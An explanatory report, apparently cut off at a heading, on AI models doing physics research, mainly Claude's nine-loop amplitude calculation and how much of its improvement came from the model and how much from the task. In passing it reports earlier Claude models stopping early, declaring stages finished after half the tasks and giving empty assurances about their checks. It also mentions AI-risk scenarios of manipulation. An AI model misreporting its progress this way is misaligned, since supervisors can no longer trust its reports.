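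Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a differentiable version, which also calculates how each prediction changes with the inputs. This makes fitting a model to data much faster. Research groups had already built differentiable solvers with some of the features of CLASS, one of the two standard codes, typically over months or years. Mishra-Sharma knew the science only in outline and couldn't have written the program in a reasonable time.

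Mishra-Sharma's main role was to set the goal and work out a plan with Claude. The new program was to have all the features of CLASS and agree with it to 0.1 percent, about as closely as CLASS agrees with CAMB, the other standard code. Claude then wrote the program, tested it against CLASS, looked for the causes of any mismatch and kept notes on failed approaches to avoid repeating them. Mishra-Sharma sometimes checked its progress on a phone.

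Models still tended to stop early, as Claude had in December. Mishra-Sharma recommends using a simple loop to ask the model whether it has really finished and send it back to work, up to 20 times in the example given. Schwartz had done much the same by hand.

After a few days, the program agreed with CLASS to within one percent on its main outputs. The original target was stricter, and Mishra-Sharma says the program isn't accurate enough in every regime for production use. For a while, Claude tested it with only one set of cosmological inputs, so it could have missed errors that appeared only with others. Claude also had trouble with gauge conventions (different ways of describing the same physics) and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

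A non-expert could supervise this project because CLASS already provided correct answers to check against. Schwartz had no such reference for his resummed curve. The solver shows that Claude could make progress on a long technical project for days, but it is little evidence of how well Claude would have noticed its own mistakes without a reference.

### Feynman diagrams that Claude couldn't do

Jacques Distler, a physicist at the University of Texas, had a much worse experience with Claude Opus 4.7, which he was using through Claude Code. In Distler (2026), *Code*, a blog post of 16 May, he wrote that he was only moderately impressed by its physics abilities. He was most impressed that it had answered a question by admitting it didn't know.

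Distler found Claude extraordinarily good at programming, provided there were tests. He had it modernize two of his web applications, both with extensive test suites. In a case the tests didn't cover, Claude fixed an error in a way that would crash the program on unusual characters such as 𝔸, and Distler had to tell it to correct this and add a test.

Four days later, Distler added in a comment that his collaborator Andreas Karch had been trying to get Claude to evaluate a set of Feynman diagrams for their joint project. The results were "nothing short of hopeless". Distler found this remarkable because software packages have done such calculations for decades, and any second-year graduate student can do them.

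Schwartz had placed Claude at that same level five months earlier, but the two reports are hard to compare. Distler named the model he was using but not the one Karch used, and he didn't describe the prompts or the errors, or say whether Claude had access to the existing packages. The theory was also unusual, with three dimensions and a very large number of fields, so Claude may have had fewer worked examples to draw on. Distler said he would have to do the whole computation himself, and the discussion ended the next day without news of another attempt.

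The failure is second-hand and thinly described, but successes get press releases and failures mostly don't. There may be many more like it.

### Opinion in early August

Physicists still disagreed widely about AI that summer. In a chart on 4gravitons, von Hippel sorted them into three groups: those who expect AI geniuses, those who think AI can do routine work but nothing really creative, and those who think it is all hype. He split each group again by whether its members think academia is mostly fine, and said he had come across all six combinations.

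On 7 August, in the 4gravitons post that set the nine-loop challenge, he still referred to the "student-level results that have come out so far". Others had been far more enthusiastic. Lupsasca had called the gluon formula the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI, and in OpenAI's announcement Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had described the paper as "clearly journal-level research".

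Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. The gluon formula didn't meet von Hippel's standard of computational difficulty, however clever its proof, because the hard part was finding a pattern in expressions people could already write down.

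## How was the nine-loop calculation of September 2026 done?

On 7 August 2026, von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that he would "really start to worry" once AI did something meaningful in scattering amplitudes, his old field. He listed a few problems that would count. One was whether N=8 supergravity, a highly symmetric theory of gravity, gives infinite answers at seven loops. Another was calculating the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills at nine loops. He would also accept one more loop than the current record in collider physics or gravitational-wave physics. He required that the AI use only the kind of computers an academic can get.

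Von Hippel cared about computing power partly because it matters in arguments about AI risk. In some of the most frightening scenarios, an AI simulates molecules to design self-replicating nanobots, or simulates human minds to manipulate people. Critics reply that this would take more computing power than anyone has. That reply would be less reassuring if an AI got around a computing limit that specialists took seriously. Von Hippel also wanted a problem similar to one he had tried himself, so he would know it was hard.

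Before the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had reached nine loops for at most a few thousand dollars. The problem had needed much less computing power than he expected. That makes the result impressive in practical terms, but it gives little evidence about whether AI can get around a real computing limit, which he had wanted to test.

### The record before Claude

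The six-gluon amplitude comes in two main types. In the simpler one, called MHV (maximally helicity-violating), two gluons have negative helicity and four have positive. In the other, NMHV (next-to-MHV), there are three of each.

Physicists had calculated the MHV amplitude to three loops by 2011. The Chinese AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) notes in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026) that von Hippel co-authored the five-loop paper of 2016 and the six- and seven-loop results of 2019. *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory at Six and Seven Loops* (2019) presented the 2019 results, which took the MHV amplitude to seven loops and the NMHV amplitude to six. The team worked directly with the six-gluon amplitude and identified it by its symmetries and its behaviour in various limits.

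Dixon and Liu (2023), in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, reached the eighth loop indirectly, starting from the three-point form factor. This quantity describes how a source turns into three particles, much as a Higgs boson can turn into gluons. It is easier to calculate than the six-gluon amplitude because it depends on two independent ratios of momenta instead of three.

Antipodal duality then converts the form factor into the amplitude. Roughly, reading each term of the form factor backwards and translating its letters gives a term of the amplitude. This works only on a two-dimensional surface within the amplitude's three-dimensional range, so Dixon and Liu had to extend the answer to the rest, and they found remarkably few ambiguities in doing so. Nobody knows quite why the duality holds, and Dixon and Li described it in 2026 as "not well understood".

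Dixon's group had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023, according to Xinzhiyuan.

### How the bootstrap works

The bootstrap method replaces difficult integrals with linear equations. Physicists know from earlier loops which kinds of function can appear in the answer, so they write it as a sum of all these functions, each multiplied by an unknown number. Each physical condition gives equations for these numbers, and with enough conditions only one solution remains.

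Physicists keep track of the functions using the symbol, which encodes each function as a sum of "words". For example, the symbol of ln²x is 2xx, because differentiating ln²x gives 2 ln x times the derivative of ln x. For the three-point form factor, the alphabet has six letters, a to f. Each letter is a simple combination of three ratios u, v and w, which add up to one. For instance, a is √(u/vw) and d is (1 − u)/u. A word has two letters for each loop, so words at nine loops have 18 letters.

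At one loop, there are only 36 possible words, and one can do the whole calculation by hand using the rules that Dixon and Li list. The first letter of a word determines where the function can have a discontinuity. Physics allows discontinuities only at places that correspond to a, b and c, which leaves 18 words. The three outgoing particles are also interchangeable, so words that turn into one another when we relabel the particles must have the same coefficient. The candidate now has four unknowns, p, q, r and s:

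p (aa + bb + cc)
+ q (ab + ac + ba + bc + ca + cb)
+ r (ad + be + cf)
+ s (ae + af + bd + bf + cd + ce)

Three more conditions determine all four:

| Condition | Equation |
| --- | --- |
| a can't be next to d, b next to e, or c next to f | r = 0 |
| Every word must end in d, e or f | p = 0 and q = 0 |
| The answer must have the right behaviour when two particles fly off in almost the same direction | s = −2 |

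The only survivor is −2 (ae + af + bd + bf + cd + ce), which is the correct one-loop symbol.

An equation usually involves several unknowns. Dixon and Li also study a second form factor, for a different source, which uses the same alphabet but has different rules for how words end. The starting candidate is the same, but words can't end in d, e or f, so s = 0. The coefficients of words that start with the same letter and end in a, b or c must add up to zero. For words starting with a, this means p + 2q = 0. The same kind of limit then sets q to 1, so p = −2, which gives a different answer from the first form factor.

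Longer words must satisfy further conditions. Differentiating a function with respect to u and then v must give the same result as differentiating in the opposite order, which relates the coefficients of many different words. Another rule applies to three neighbouring letters.

Dixon and Li describe some of the rules about word endings as empirical, meaning that physicists noticed them at lower loops and assumed, without proof, that they would continue. Each new loop reveals another layer of such rules, which helps with the next loop. If one of the assumed rules were wrong, the equations would probably have no solution at all, because there are normally far more equations than unknowns.

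### Why size was the obstacle

A nine-loop calculation requires no new principle, but there are about 100 trillion possible 18-letter words. The rules leave only a small fraction of the words' coefficients independent. For example, six-letter words could have 46,656 coefficients, but only 242 independent combinations of them appear in Dixon and Li's eight-loop result for the second form factor. Even so, the number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of loops.

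Physicists build a candidate for very long words by cutting the words in the middle. They list the possible first halves and the possible second halves, then assign an unknown to each pair. At eight loops, Dixon and Li had 1,495 first halves and 403 second halves, which gave 602,485 unknowns.

The older approach would have given 1.85 million unknowns for the nine-loop form factor, according to Xinzhiyuan, and the equations would not have fit in the computer's memory. A square table with 1.85 million rows and columns would take up roughly 27 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Most entries in the real table are zeros, which a program needn't store, but many of them become nonzero as the program eliminates unknowns.

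The answers are also very long. Written out in full on the surface where the duality holds, the eight-loop symbol has 1.67 billion terms and the nine-loop symbol has more than 30 billion, about 18 times as many.

One wrong sign in the code can also ruin everything that follows, which is why Xinzhiyuan compares the calculation to building a house of cards. So even someone who knew the method well could spend years on the ninth loop.

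### What Claude did

The Anthropic physicists used Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Science, the company's harness for scientific work. Their prompt only asked Claude to compute the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills. One of them then told Claude that they were going to bed and would be away for some hours, and asked it to keep working unless told to stop and to report its progress every four to six hours. Zhang says that apart from this, they only asked for progress reports.

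Claude worked for several days and calculated the amplitude in two ways, both based on methods that Dixon and his collaborators had published.

In one route, Claude applied the bootstrap directly to the six-gluon amplitude, as the record calculation of 2019 had done. It wrote the code in Python and used SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy isn't known for its speed, so the fact that it was fast enough here suggests that careful organization mattered more than computing power.

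The other route used the same indirect method as the eight-loop calculation. Claude first calculated the nine-loop form factor, then used antipodal duality to translate it into the amplitude, without evaluating any Feynman integrals. The problem began with 1.85 million unknowns, too many to fit in memory. Claude reduced them to 76,000 by using the duality to guess part of the answer in advance and combining this with the symmetries of the problem. By the same rough estimate as before, a table for that many unknowns takes up about 46 gigabytes, which a good workstation can hold. The physical conditions then left exactly one solution.

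To avoid rounding errors, Claude did this part of the work entirely with whole numbers. Solving large systems of equations exactly tends to produce fractions with huge numerators and denominators in the intermediate steps. A standard trick is to keep only the remainder of each number after division by a large prime, and to reconstruct the true values at the end. Dixon and Li needed only one ten-digit prime for their eight-loop form factor, because the coefficients in its symbol turned out to be whole numbers. Claude could check its results by repeating the calculation with another prime, which is an easy way to catch accidents.

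The reduction to 76,000 unknowns is the most inventive step in the published accounts. Its ingredients were already known, since the duality predates the eight-loop calculation and physicists routinely use symmetry to shrink such problems. The new idea was to use the duality to supply part of the form factor as well as to translate the finished result. According to these accounts, Claude came up with this idea, but a full record of the session would be needed to be sure that nothing in the instructions or the harness suggested it.

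The guess also carried some risk because nobody has proved the duality, but the direct route provides a check on it. According to Zhang, the two routes were independent and agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. These presumably belong to a compact form of the answer, since the fully expanded one has billions of terms. Two calculations with different unknowns and equations seem very unlikely to agree to that extent by accident, though they could share a mistake if both relied on the same wrong assumption about the physics.

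### What it cost

Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at ordinary customer prices, so the total was a few thousand dollars. Most of this paid for Claude. Running the Python code for the direct route on 96 processors for a week cost only about $100. That is about 16,000 processor-hours at well under a cent each, so the machines must have been very cheap, but an academic could afford it even at several times the price.

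On 4gravitons, von Hippel put the cost at about $1,000, which seems to refer to a single route, and said that the model accounted for at least 90 percent of it. He found this crazy, because it meant using roughly ten times as much computing as human-written code would have needed. But he had applied for research grants that budgeted more than $1,000 a year for travel, and he thought a new result was a much better use of the money than airfare.

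The bill doesn't include the time of the two Anthropic physicists, the cost of developing the model and the harness, or any earlier failed attempts, though none of the accounts mentions any. It is also hard to compare Claude with a human team, because much of the time from 2011 to 2023 went into inventing the methods that Claude then used.

### Dixon's check

Anthropic's physicists brought the result to Dixon on 1 September. He spent two weeks checking it and found it correct. His group was unusually well prepared to check it because they had been training their own transformer, the type of neural network behind Claude, to predict amplitudes at higher loops. Such a network's predictions can easily be wrong, so the group already had tools to test any candidate answer. Claude also delivered its answer in the file format the group used.

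Dixon wrote that most theoretical physicists he knew had already accepted that language models would one day transform the field, but didn't know when that day would come for them. His came on 1 September. He said he wasn't heartbroken, partly because his own project had the same aim. He guessed that Claude was about a million times larger than his group's transformer. It also helped that Claude had used his group's methods. He was checking Claude's result, and he felt that Claude was also checking all of his group's earlier work. He thought Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors.

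His collaborator Kyle Cranmer was a little more disappointed. He wrote on X that he had just learned Anthropic had scooped the group and that he was still taking it in. He wasn't very surprised, but wished the group had had the time and resources to do the calculation itself.

When von Hippel posted his challenge, he expected any company that took it up to talk to a specialist first, as OpenAI had done with the gluon formula. He felt "more than a little blindsided" when Anthropic solved the problem and contacted Dixon afterwards. He has since asked the company to approach the scientists involved before it tries any other problems on his list.

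### How far to trust the account

There are good reasons to believe the answer. Two calculations agree, the previous record holder has checked it, and the files are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. The evidence for how little help Claude had is weaker, because it comes from Anthropic and von Hippel says he has not seen the logs.

Von Hippel believed the company's story mainly because it didn't seem outlandish. From other scientific work he had seen done with AI, he thought a system like Claude Science should be able to follow a recipe of this kind. When he asked the two physicists for details, they looked them up on the spot and didn't seem to be steering him towards a polished message. He also pointed out that they hadn't used an internal model, so scientists who tried similar problems would soon find out if they had exaggerated.

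Xinzhiyuan gives 1 September as the release date of Fable 5.1. The calculation was finished by then, so Anthropic's physicists must have used the model slightly before the public could. Other researchers had access by the time the company announced the result on 25 September, so they can still repeat the experiment.

Von Hippel asked for the payment because, as a freelance writer, he has no salary. The rate was about the middle of what he would have earned from journalism in the same time. Anthropic could suggest light edits to his essay, and it asked him to clarify a few points and add more of the science. He signed nothing, not even a non-disclosure agreement, so that he could complain publicly if the company pushed him, which he says it didn't. Anthropic gave Dixon usage credits. Neither arrangement gives much reason to doubt the mathematics, which anyone with the right tools can check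 from the files. Zhang noted at the end of September that other physicists had not yet examined the details of the method.

### Nine and ten loops in Beijing

A few days after he heard from Anthropic, von Hippel learned that He Song of the Institute of Theoretical Physics in Beijing, working with two students, Li Xiang and Jing Jirong, had also reached nine loops. Dixon joked that first a machine had scooped him, and then humans and a machine together. The Beijing group put the symbols of the six-particle amplitude from two to nine loops on Zenodo on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement but more than two weeks after Dixon had received Claude's result.

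By 1 October, when Han reported on the work, the group had the ten-loop symbols of both the MHV and the NMHV amplitude. It then used antipodal duality in the opposite direction to Dixon and Liu, to obtain the ten-loop form factor from the amplitude. The form factor's symbol has 538,819,472,142 terms, again about 18 times as many as at nine loops.

The group owed its speed mostly to a new method that the two students had developed. Physicists often use symmetry late in a calculation, to filter candidates or check the result, but Li and Jing built it into every step. They split the problem from the start into parts related by symmetry, which avoids repeated work and saves memory. In the small one-loop example above, imposing the symmetry at the beginning reduced 18 unknowns to four. With the new method, the group could construct the space of candidates for these calculations on a single workstation.

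Once everything was ready, the nine-loop calculation for both amplitudes took less than half a day. After further improvements, the ten-loop calculation for both took less than a day. He Song warned that these running times exclude much earlier work on theory, algorithms and code. As part of that work, Li Zhenjie, a former PhD student in the group who has since worked with Dixon at SLAC, had developed more efficient algorithms for the bootstrap. Li Xiang and a former postdoc, Jiang Xuhang, had then turned many of the steps into reusable programs.

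AI had a much smaller part in this work than it did at Anthropic. The group used OpenAI's GPT-6 for some of the tedious calculations needed to impose the physical conditions, and to help automate parts of the process. The researchers devised the algorithms and the overall approach. Jing had just finished an undergraduate degree when he joined the project, and he started graduate school that September.

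Both groups call their result a nine-loop amplitude, but they calculated different things:

| | Claude | Beijing group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest loop | Nine | Ten |
| Types of amplitude | MHV | MHV and NMHV |
| Form of the answer | Full function | Symbol |
| Method | Published methods, by two routes | New method that uses symmetry at every step |
| Part played by AI | Wrote the code and carried out the calculation | Helped with some conditions and some automation |
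| Running time | Several days | Less than half a day for nine loops, less than a day for ten |
| Made public | 25 September | 17 September for nine loops |

A function can contain constants that its symbol leaves out. For example, ln²x and ln²x + π² have the same symbol, because the constant disappears when we differentiate. We need these constants to calculate a numerical value for the amplitude. In a real calculation, constants also multiply other functions, so the symbol can leave out many terms. Of the 602,485 unknowns in Dixon and Li's eight-loop candidate, 98,332 (about 16 percent) did not appear in the symbol.

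The Beijing group reached a higher loop order and covered a second type of amplitude, while Claude obtained a more complete answer for one type at nine loops. Von Hippel said the Beijing group had got "most of the result" with much less help from AI. This seems fair for nine loops, but it leaves out the NMHV amplitude, which Claude didn't calculate.

Whether the symbol or the full function is more useful depends on what physicists want to do next. They can search for patterns in a symbol without knowing the full function. Dixon and Li, for example, found a rule that predicts some coefficients of their form factor from those at lower loops, and the ten-loop result gives physicists much more data to search for such rules.

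Other questions require the full function. In most quantum theories, the series of loop corrections eventually stops getting closer to the true answer, however weak the force. In planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, physicists expect the series to converge as long as the force is weak enough. If so, each coefficient should eventually be about −16 times the one before. Dixon and Li found nearly this ratio for their form factor over much of one region by eight loops. For the six-gluon amplitude, the ratios between coefficients were still changing at eight loops when one of the momentum ratios was large. Claude's nine-loop function gives physicists another value to test, but they would have to fill in the missing constants before using the ten-loop symbol in the same way.

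## How much of the jump was due to the model and how much to the task?

In December 2025 Claude needed close supervision, and in September 2026 it needed almost none. If only the model had changed in between, the model would deserve all the credit. But nearly everything else changed as well:

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5, with help from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
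| Harness | Claude Code | Claude Science |
| How settled the method was | A 2022 paper covered two similar quantities, but the new one needed its own jet functions | Several papers had used the same methods, up to eight loops |
| How easy it was to check the answer | An expert had to read the derivation, because the obvious tests missed the main error | Wrong equations would probably have no solution, and two routes had to agree |
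| Scientific input during the run | 50–60 hours of supervision | None reported, only requests for progress updates |
| Who chose the problem | Schwartz, who was confident he could solve it himself | Two Anthropic physicists, from von Hippel's short list |
| Computing | 36 million tokens and about 40 hours of simulations | $1,000–2,000 for each route, including about 16,000 processor-hours for one of them |

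Testing Opus 4.5 alone on the nine-loop amplitude and Fable 5.1 alone on the C-parameter would help separate these differences.

The difference in processor time probably mattered less than some of the others. The September run used about 400 times as many processor-hours, but these cost only about $100, so Schwartz could have bought them if he had needed them.

The harness is a more serious complication. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Claude adds programs to Schwartz's toolkit as it works, which makes later problems easier even though the model's weights don't change. Claude Science may have helped Fable 5.1 in a similar way, and we can't separate its effect from the model's.

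The amount of guidance partly reflects what the models could do, because Schwartz also began with a single prompt and stepped in only after every frontier model had failed. Fable 5.1 succeeded at a one-prompt task in September. Comparing these two single-prompt attempts is the closest we have to a fair comparison, but Schwartz asked for a whole paper, whereas Anthropic's physicists wanted one mathematical object.

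### The case for the task

Both projects built on published methods, but following them was much safer in September. Claude's worst mistake in December was reusing the jet functions from the 2022 paper where they no longer applied. In September, the rules of the bootstrap carried over from eight loops to nine, so Claude could succeed by applying them carefully, without having to notice that a published formula was wrong for its problem.

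Claude could also check its own work more easily, because a model can run tests on an amplitude without a supervisor. Dixon and Liu's *An eight loop amplitude* lists five kinds of limit in which they tested their result. In one of them, two of the six particles become nearly parallel, and the amplitude must become a simpler one that physicists already know.

The ease of checking this task matters because Opus 4.5 was bad at checking its work honestly. A solution to a huge system of equations that normally has either one solution or none is much harder to fake than a smooth plot. Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that Anthropic had happened to pick a problem "particularly easy to verify". Dixon did his own check after the run, so Claude didn't depend on him to find its mistakes.

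The problem also turned out to be easier than von Hippel had thought, and the Beijing group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. This suggests that some results in amplitude research were easier to reach than specialists realised, and that someone would soon have reached nine loops without Claude.

But none of this explains why the problem was still open after Dixon's group had worked on it for three years. Von Hippel himself says the recipe isn't easy. The Beijing group's success is also weaker evidence that the problem was easy than it first appears, because the group relied on a new method and years of earlier programming. Han reports that the group now plans to build the method into a program called AsymBoot, so that later projects won't have to start from scratch. The group's success shows that people who had prepared for the problem could solve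 it, whereas Claude started from the published papers and finished in days.

### The case for the model

The best argument that the model became more capable is that the task didn't get any easier. The eight-loop method had been public since 2023, and the processors for one route cost about as much as a textbook. If Claude couldn't have done the nine-loop calculation in March 2026, the model or the harness must have improved by September. Von Hippel says, "I don't think they could have done this six months ago."

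He is well placed to judge because he worked on the earlier loops, but this is still a judgement. That no AI had succeeded by March means little if nobody had tried, and Anthropic took up the problem only after von Hippel's challenge in August. The idea for the challenge came from a June conference in Dixon's honour, where the physicist Anastasia Volovich called the nine-loop calculation a benchmark for measuring any "AI takeover". For the gluon formula, Strominger's team reportedly tried the same problem on ChatGPT in spring 2025, and it failed.

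The December project offers some indirect evidence. Near its end, Schwartz gave Claude a written guide for calculating the resummation to a higher accuracy, and Claude couldn't turn it into working code. According to his account, which Anthropic published, Claude kept simplifying formulas to match patterns from other examples and ignored the features of his case. Debugging took hours. The skill the nine-loop calculation demanded most was also following a set procedure, and Fable 5.1 had to follow a longer one for days.

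Since nobody corrected Fable 5.1 during the run, it must have found whatever errors it made itself. This is a large improvement on a model that stopped looking after finding one mistake. But the bootstrap also made errors easier to find. Fable 5.1 may have been just as inclined as Opus 4.5 to oversimplify but had more chances to notice. I suspect this accounts for some of the improvement, though it doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 kept going for days when Opus 4.5 had declared a stage finished after half its tasks. A harness that prompts the model to continue could explain that.

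The low cost counts against another explanation, that Anthropic simply spent more than anyone else would. Von Hippel contrasted the cost of about $1,000 with the $15 million OpenAI had paid to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic also used a public model, so it didn't need an internal one trained specially for amplitudes.

Later results make it less likely that the ability is confined to amplitudes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026), the next version of the model finished a calculation that physicists had set up more than 20 years earlier. Claude showed that the Hawking–Page transition, an abrupt change linked to black holes forming, still happens under conditions in which the shape of spacetime is no longer well defined. It also found the exact limit of the simplest version of the modular bootstrap, a technique for testing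 candidate theories of quantum gravity.

These subjects differ from scattering amplitudes, but the tasks resemble earlier ones. Other people had set up the first calculation, and the second required an exact answer using an existing technique. The tasks show Claude working on a wider range of topics, but they give less evidence about whether it can handle a different kind of task.

### Claude-shaped science

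Schwartz has found that both explanations apply to his own research. After failing with more ambitious problems, he let Claude look for problems that suited it.

In the October essay on this change of approach, Schwartz says everyone notices that the models know more and make fewer mistakes. But academic scientists who try to use them in their own work "often feel a disconnect", even as the models solve longstanding problems elsewhere. We'd expect this if the headline results came from tasks that suited the models unusually well.

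His toolkit, BootLoops, illustrates what makes a problem well suited to Claude. The method usually exists already, but in a field far from the problem. Few people know both particle physics and ecology well enough to notice that the same integral appears in both, but a language model is trained on both. It also helps if answers are "hard to produce and easy to check", as Schwartz says of formulas for the integrals in loop calculations.

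Schwartz designed the toolkit to depend as little as possible on Claude's judgement. A person sets the target and the standard of accuracy. Claude plans the calculation and runs the programs, which compute every number. When a tool is missing, Claude writes one and tests it on cases with known answers. Schwartz adopted some of the programs from other researchers, but the work on loop integrals alone required about a hundred new ones.

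To find a formula for an integral, Claude first works out where the integral can become infinite or stop varying smoothly, which limits the functions that can appear in the answer. Claude then writes down a general combination of those functions, much as in the nine-loop bootstrap, and uses exact conditions to reduce the number of unknown coefficients to between 100 and 1,000. For the simpler integrals, these conditions often determine the answer. Otherwise, the programs calculate the integral numerically to many digits and search for whole numbers that make the formula fit. For example, a program can identify 8.41439832… as exactly seven times the constant ζ(3), or 1.20205690…, a combination that appears in one of the three-loop results.

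Claude then has to test the formula at points that played no part in finding it. If F is the value from the formula and I is the value from a separate numerical calculation, Schwartz accepts the formula only if

|F − I| / |I| < 10⁻³⁰

at every one of these points. A wrong formula would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of passing at even a single point. This isn't a proof, as Schwartz acknowledges, but it is far better than the empty assurances he got from Claude in December.

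So far, Schwartz has formulas for 30 integrals with one to four loops. Other physicists had already published 15 of these, and the new calculations agree with all 15. He has found no earlier calculation of the other 15.

The same mathematics turns up outside physics when scientists compare hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. A fair coin would produce that exact sequence with probability 1/1024. If the coin has an unknown bias x, with every value equally likely beforehand, we average over all the possible values:

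∫₀¹ x⁸ (1 − x)² dx = 1/495

The sequence is therefore about 2.1 times as probable for a coin of unknown bias as for a fair one, which is weak evidence that the coin is biased. Biologists compare possible family trees of species in a similar way. They have to average over all possible branch lengths, and for thirty years they have estimated the result by random sampling. Schwartz's programs can calculate it exactly for many models, because the average is an integral of the same form as those in loop calculations.

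Claude found connections like this in more than a dozen fields, but many were of little interest to people in those fields. One reason may be that an exact answer matters only if an approximate one could lead to the wrong conclusion. Nobody would change their mind about the coin on learning that the ratio is 1024/495 instead of "about two", but rounding could matter a great deal if a pollution reading falls close to a legal limit. Schwartz lists the US ozone standard and Medicare's star ratings among the possible uses of the toolkit. Claude can tell that a calculation is possible, but an expert is more likely to know whether the result matters, so Schwartz worked with experts to choose the questions.

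One of the more concrete results concerns tropical forests. Stephen Hubbell had proposed that chance alone could explain how the mix of tree species changes. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation to test this against real tree counts, but it was too hard to compute for large forests. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Schwartz and Claude applied the equation to a forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and found that the mix of species there changes 4.5 times faster than Hubbell's theory allows.

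That sounds like more than a technical curiosity, but ecologists already had other ways to test the theory, and Zinner's article relies on Schwartz's account. The other applications are also hard to judge so far. Schwartz mentions string theory, clinical trials and readings of the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script, but his paper on the toolkit mostly explains the calculations and leaves the findings to separate papers.

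Between December and September, Schwartz got much more out of Claude by changing which problems he gave it and by surrounding it with programs that didn't rely on its claims. Both changes could have helped an older model too. But Claude also turned methods that existed only in papers into working programs, which is close to what Opus 4.5 had failed to do with Schwartz's guide. So a better model probably contributed to the toolkit's success, even though Schwartz built the toolkit around the model's weaknesses.

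### Missing failures

A list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves 2 percent of the hard physics problems people give it, and each attempt is independent. Ten attempts then have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have an 87 percent chance. Far more people were presumably trying AI on research problems in September than in December, so we'd expect more impressive results even if the models hadn't improved.

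Companies also have a reason to announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Von Hippel noted on 4gravitons that companies get a lot of good publicity from building AI physicists, and that this benefit won't last forever. Publicity can also affect which problems they try, because a company will prefer trying to break a famous record to attempting an obscure calculation whose result would be more useful to know about. Failures like the one Distler described become public mainly when an annoyed physicist blogs about them.

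The nine-loop result is less vulnerable to this problem than most. Specialists had named the target before Anthropic tried it, and von Hippel's list was short. Anthropic may still have failed at the other problems on the list first, or restarted the nine-loop calculation several times, since each route cost so little. Either would lower our estimate of how reliable Claude is, but Claude can still do the calculation at least sometimes.

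Selection affects the December case too, since Schwartz chose a problem he expected to work. If both cases show roughly the best that AI could do at the time, the difference between them is still some evidence of how the best results have changed, but it is much weaker evidence of what a physicist should expect from Claude on an ordinary problem.

### What a suitable task can reveal

A task can suit AI unusually well and still reveal a real new ability. Von Hippel gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depended on a large amount of carefully labelled data that few other fields had. The data helps explain why AI succeeded there so early. AlphaFold's ability to predict protein shapes was still real, but it didn't mean that AI could do the rest of biology.

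Claude is much more general than AlphaFold, and the abilities it used for the nine-loop calculation should be useful elsewhere. It had to understand several technical papers, write a large program, and keep working for days without losing track of the goal. Von Hippel's rule of thumb is that AI can probably solve a problem you can't if you think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could. This covers a lot of science. He doesn't think it covers quantum gravity as a whole, where he thinks the main difficulty is deciding which unwelcome consequences of a theory to accept.

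Which tasks are suitable also depends on the model. A calculation that takes days of careful programming didn't suit Opus 4.5, but it suited Fable 5.1. So some of what looks like a better choice of task is a result of better models, and it wouldn't make sense to attribute, say, 60 percent of the jump to the model and 40 percent to the task.

My best guess is that Opus 4.5 would have failed at nine loops without help, and that Fable 5.1 would still have needed some help with the C-parameter. I base the first half on how badly Opus 4.5 handled Schwartz's written guide and on von Hippel's view of what was possible in March. I am less certain of the second half. He Song told Han that physicists also use bootstrap ideas to study phase transitions and the early universe, but that each problem needs its own physical conditions and methods. In September, Claude could take those conditions from Dixon's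 papers. For the C-parameter, it had to notice that the conditions had changed, and the nine-loop run didn't test whether Fable 5.1 could do that.

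## Do tests on physics problems show the same rise?

People chose the C-parameter and nine-loop amplitude problems, so we can't infer much from either result about ordinary problems. A test that makes every model attempt dozens of problems is less exposed to this selection. Because the task stays the same, it is also easier to attribute a higher score to the model or its harness.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on two tests of research-level physics. It solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, a new collection organised by the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues. On CritPt, an older test, it scored no higher than its predecessor, which got 32 percent. Faulty questions and grading seem to explain most of the gap.

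### Fifty unpublished problems

In spring 2026 Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the model got it wrong but did better than Raju had expected. According to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (Ren Pingsheng, 任平生, 2026), the model reached the answer after a few hints. Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked physicists around the world for similar problems.

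*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) required each problem to relate to current research and have an unpublished answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. Some contributors took a result from their notes, but more often they changed a problem from one of their recent papers so that it had a new answer. The organisers call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because the solver extends a known result with known techniques. Without AI, a leading specialist would need about a day or less to solve a typical one, and an expert from a neighbouring area would need considerably longer.

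In one problem, the solver has to find the Page time of a model black hole, roughly the moment when its radiation starts to carry information out. Raju and others had solved a five-dimensional version in an earlier paper, and this one has four dimensions. The solver must find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that handles the points where they blow up. This took Raju about a day. Unlike in the C-parameter project, the solver is told what has changed since the earlier paper.

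The 50 problems cover 11 areas, from quantum gravity to competition between viruses that infect bacteria. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. They asked for the hardest problems people could supply, but did not remove the ones AI could solve. Many test makers do remove problems that current models get right, which lowers scores and makes the remaining problems less typical of research.

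### How the agents did

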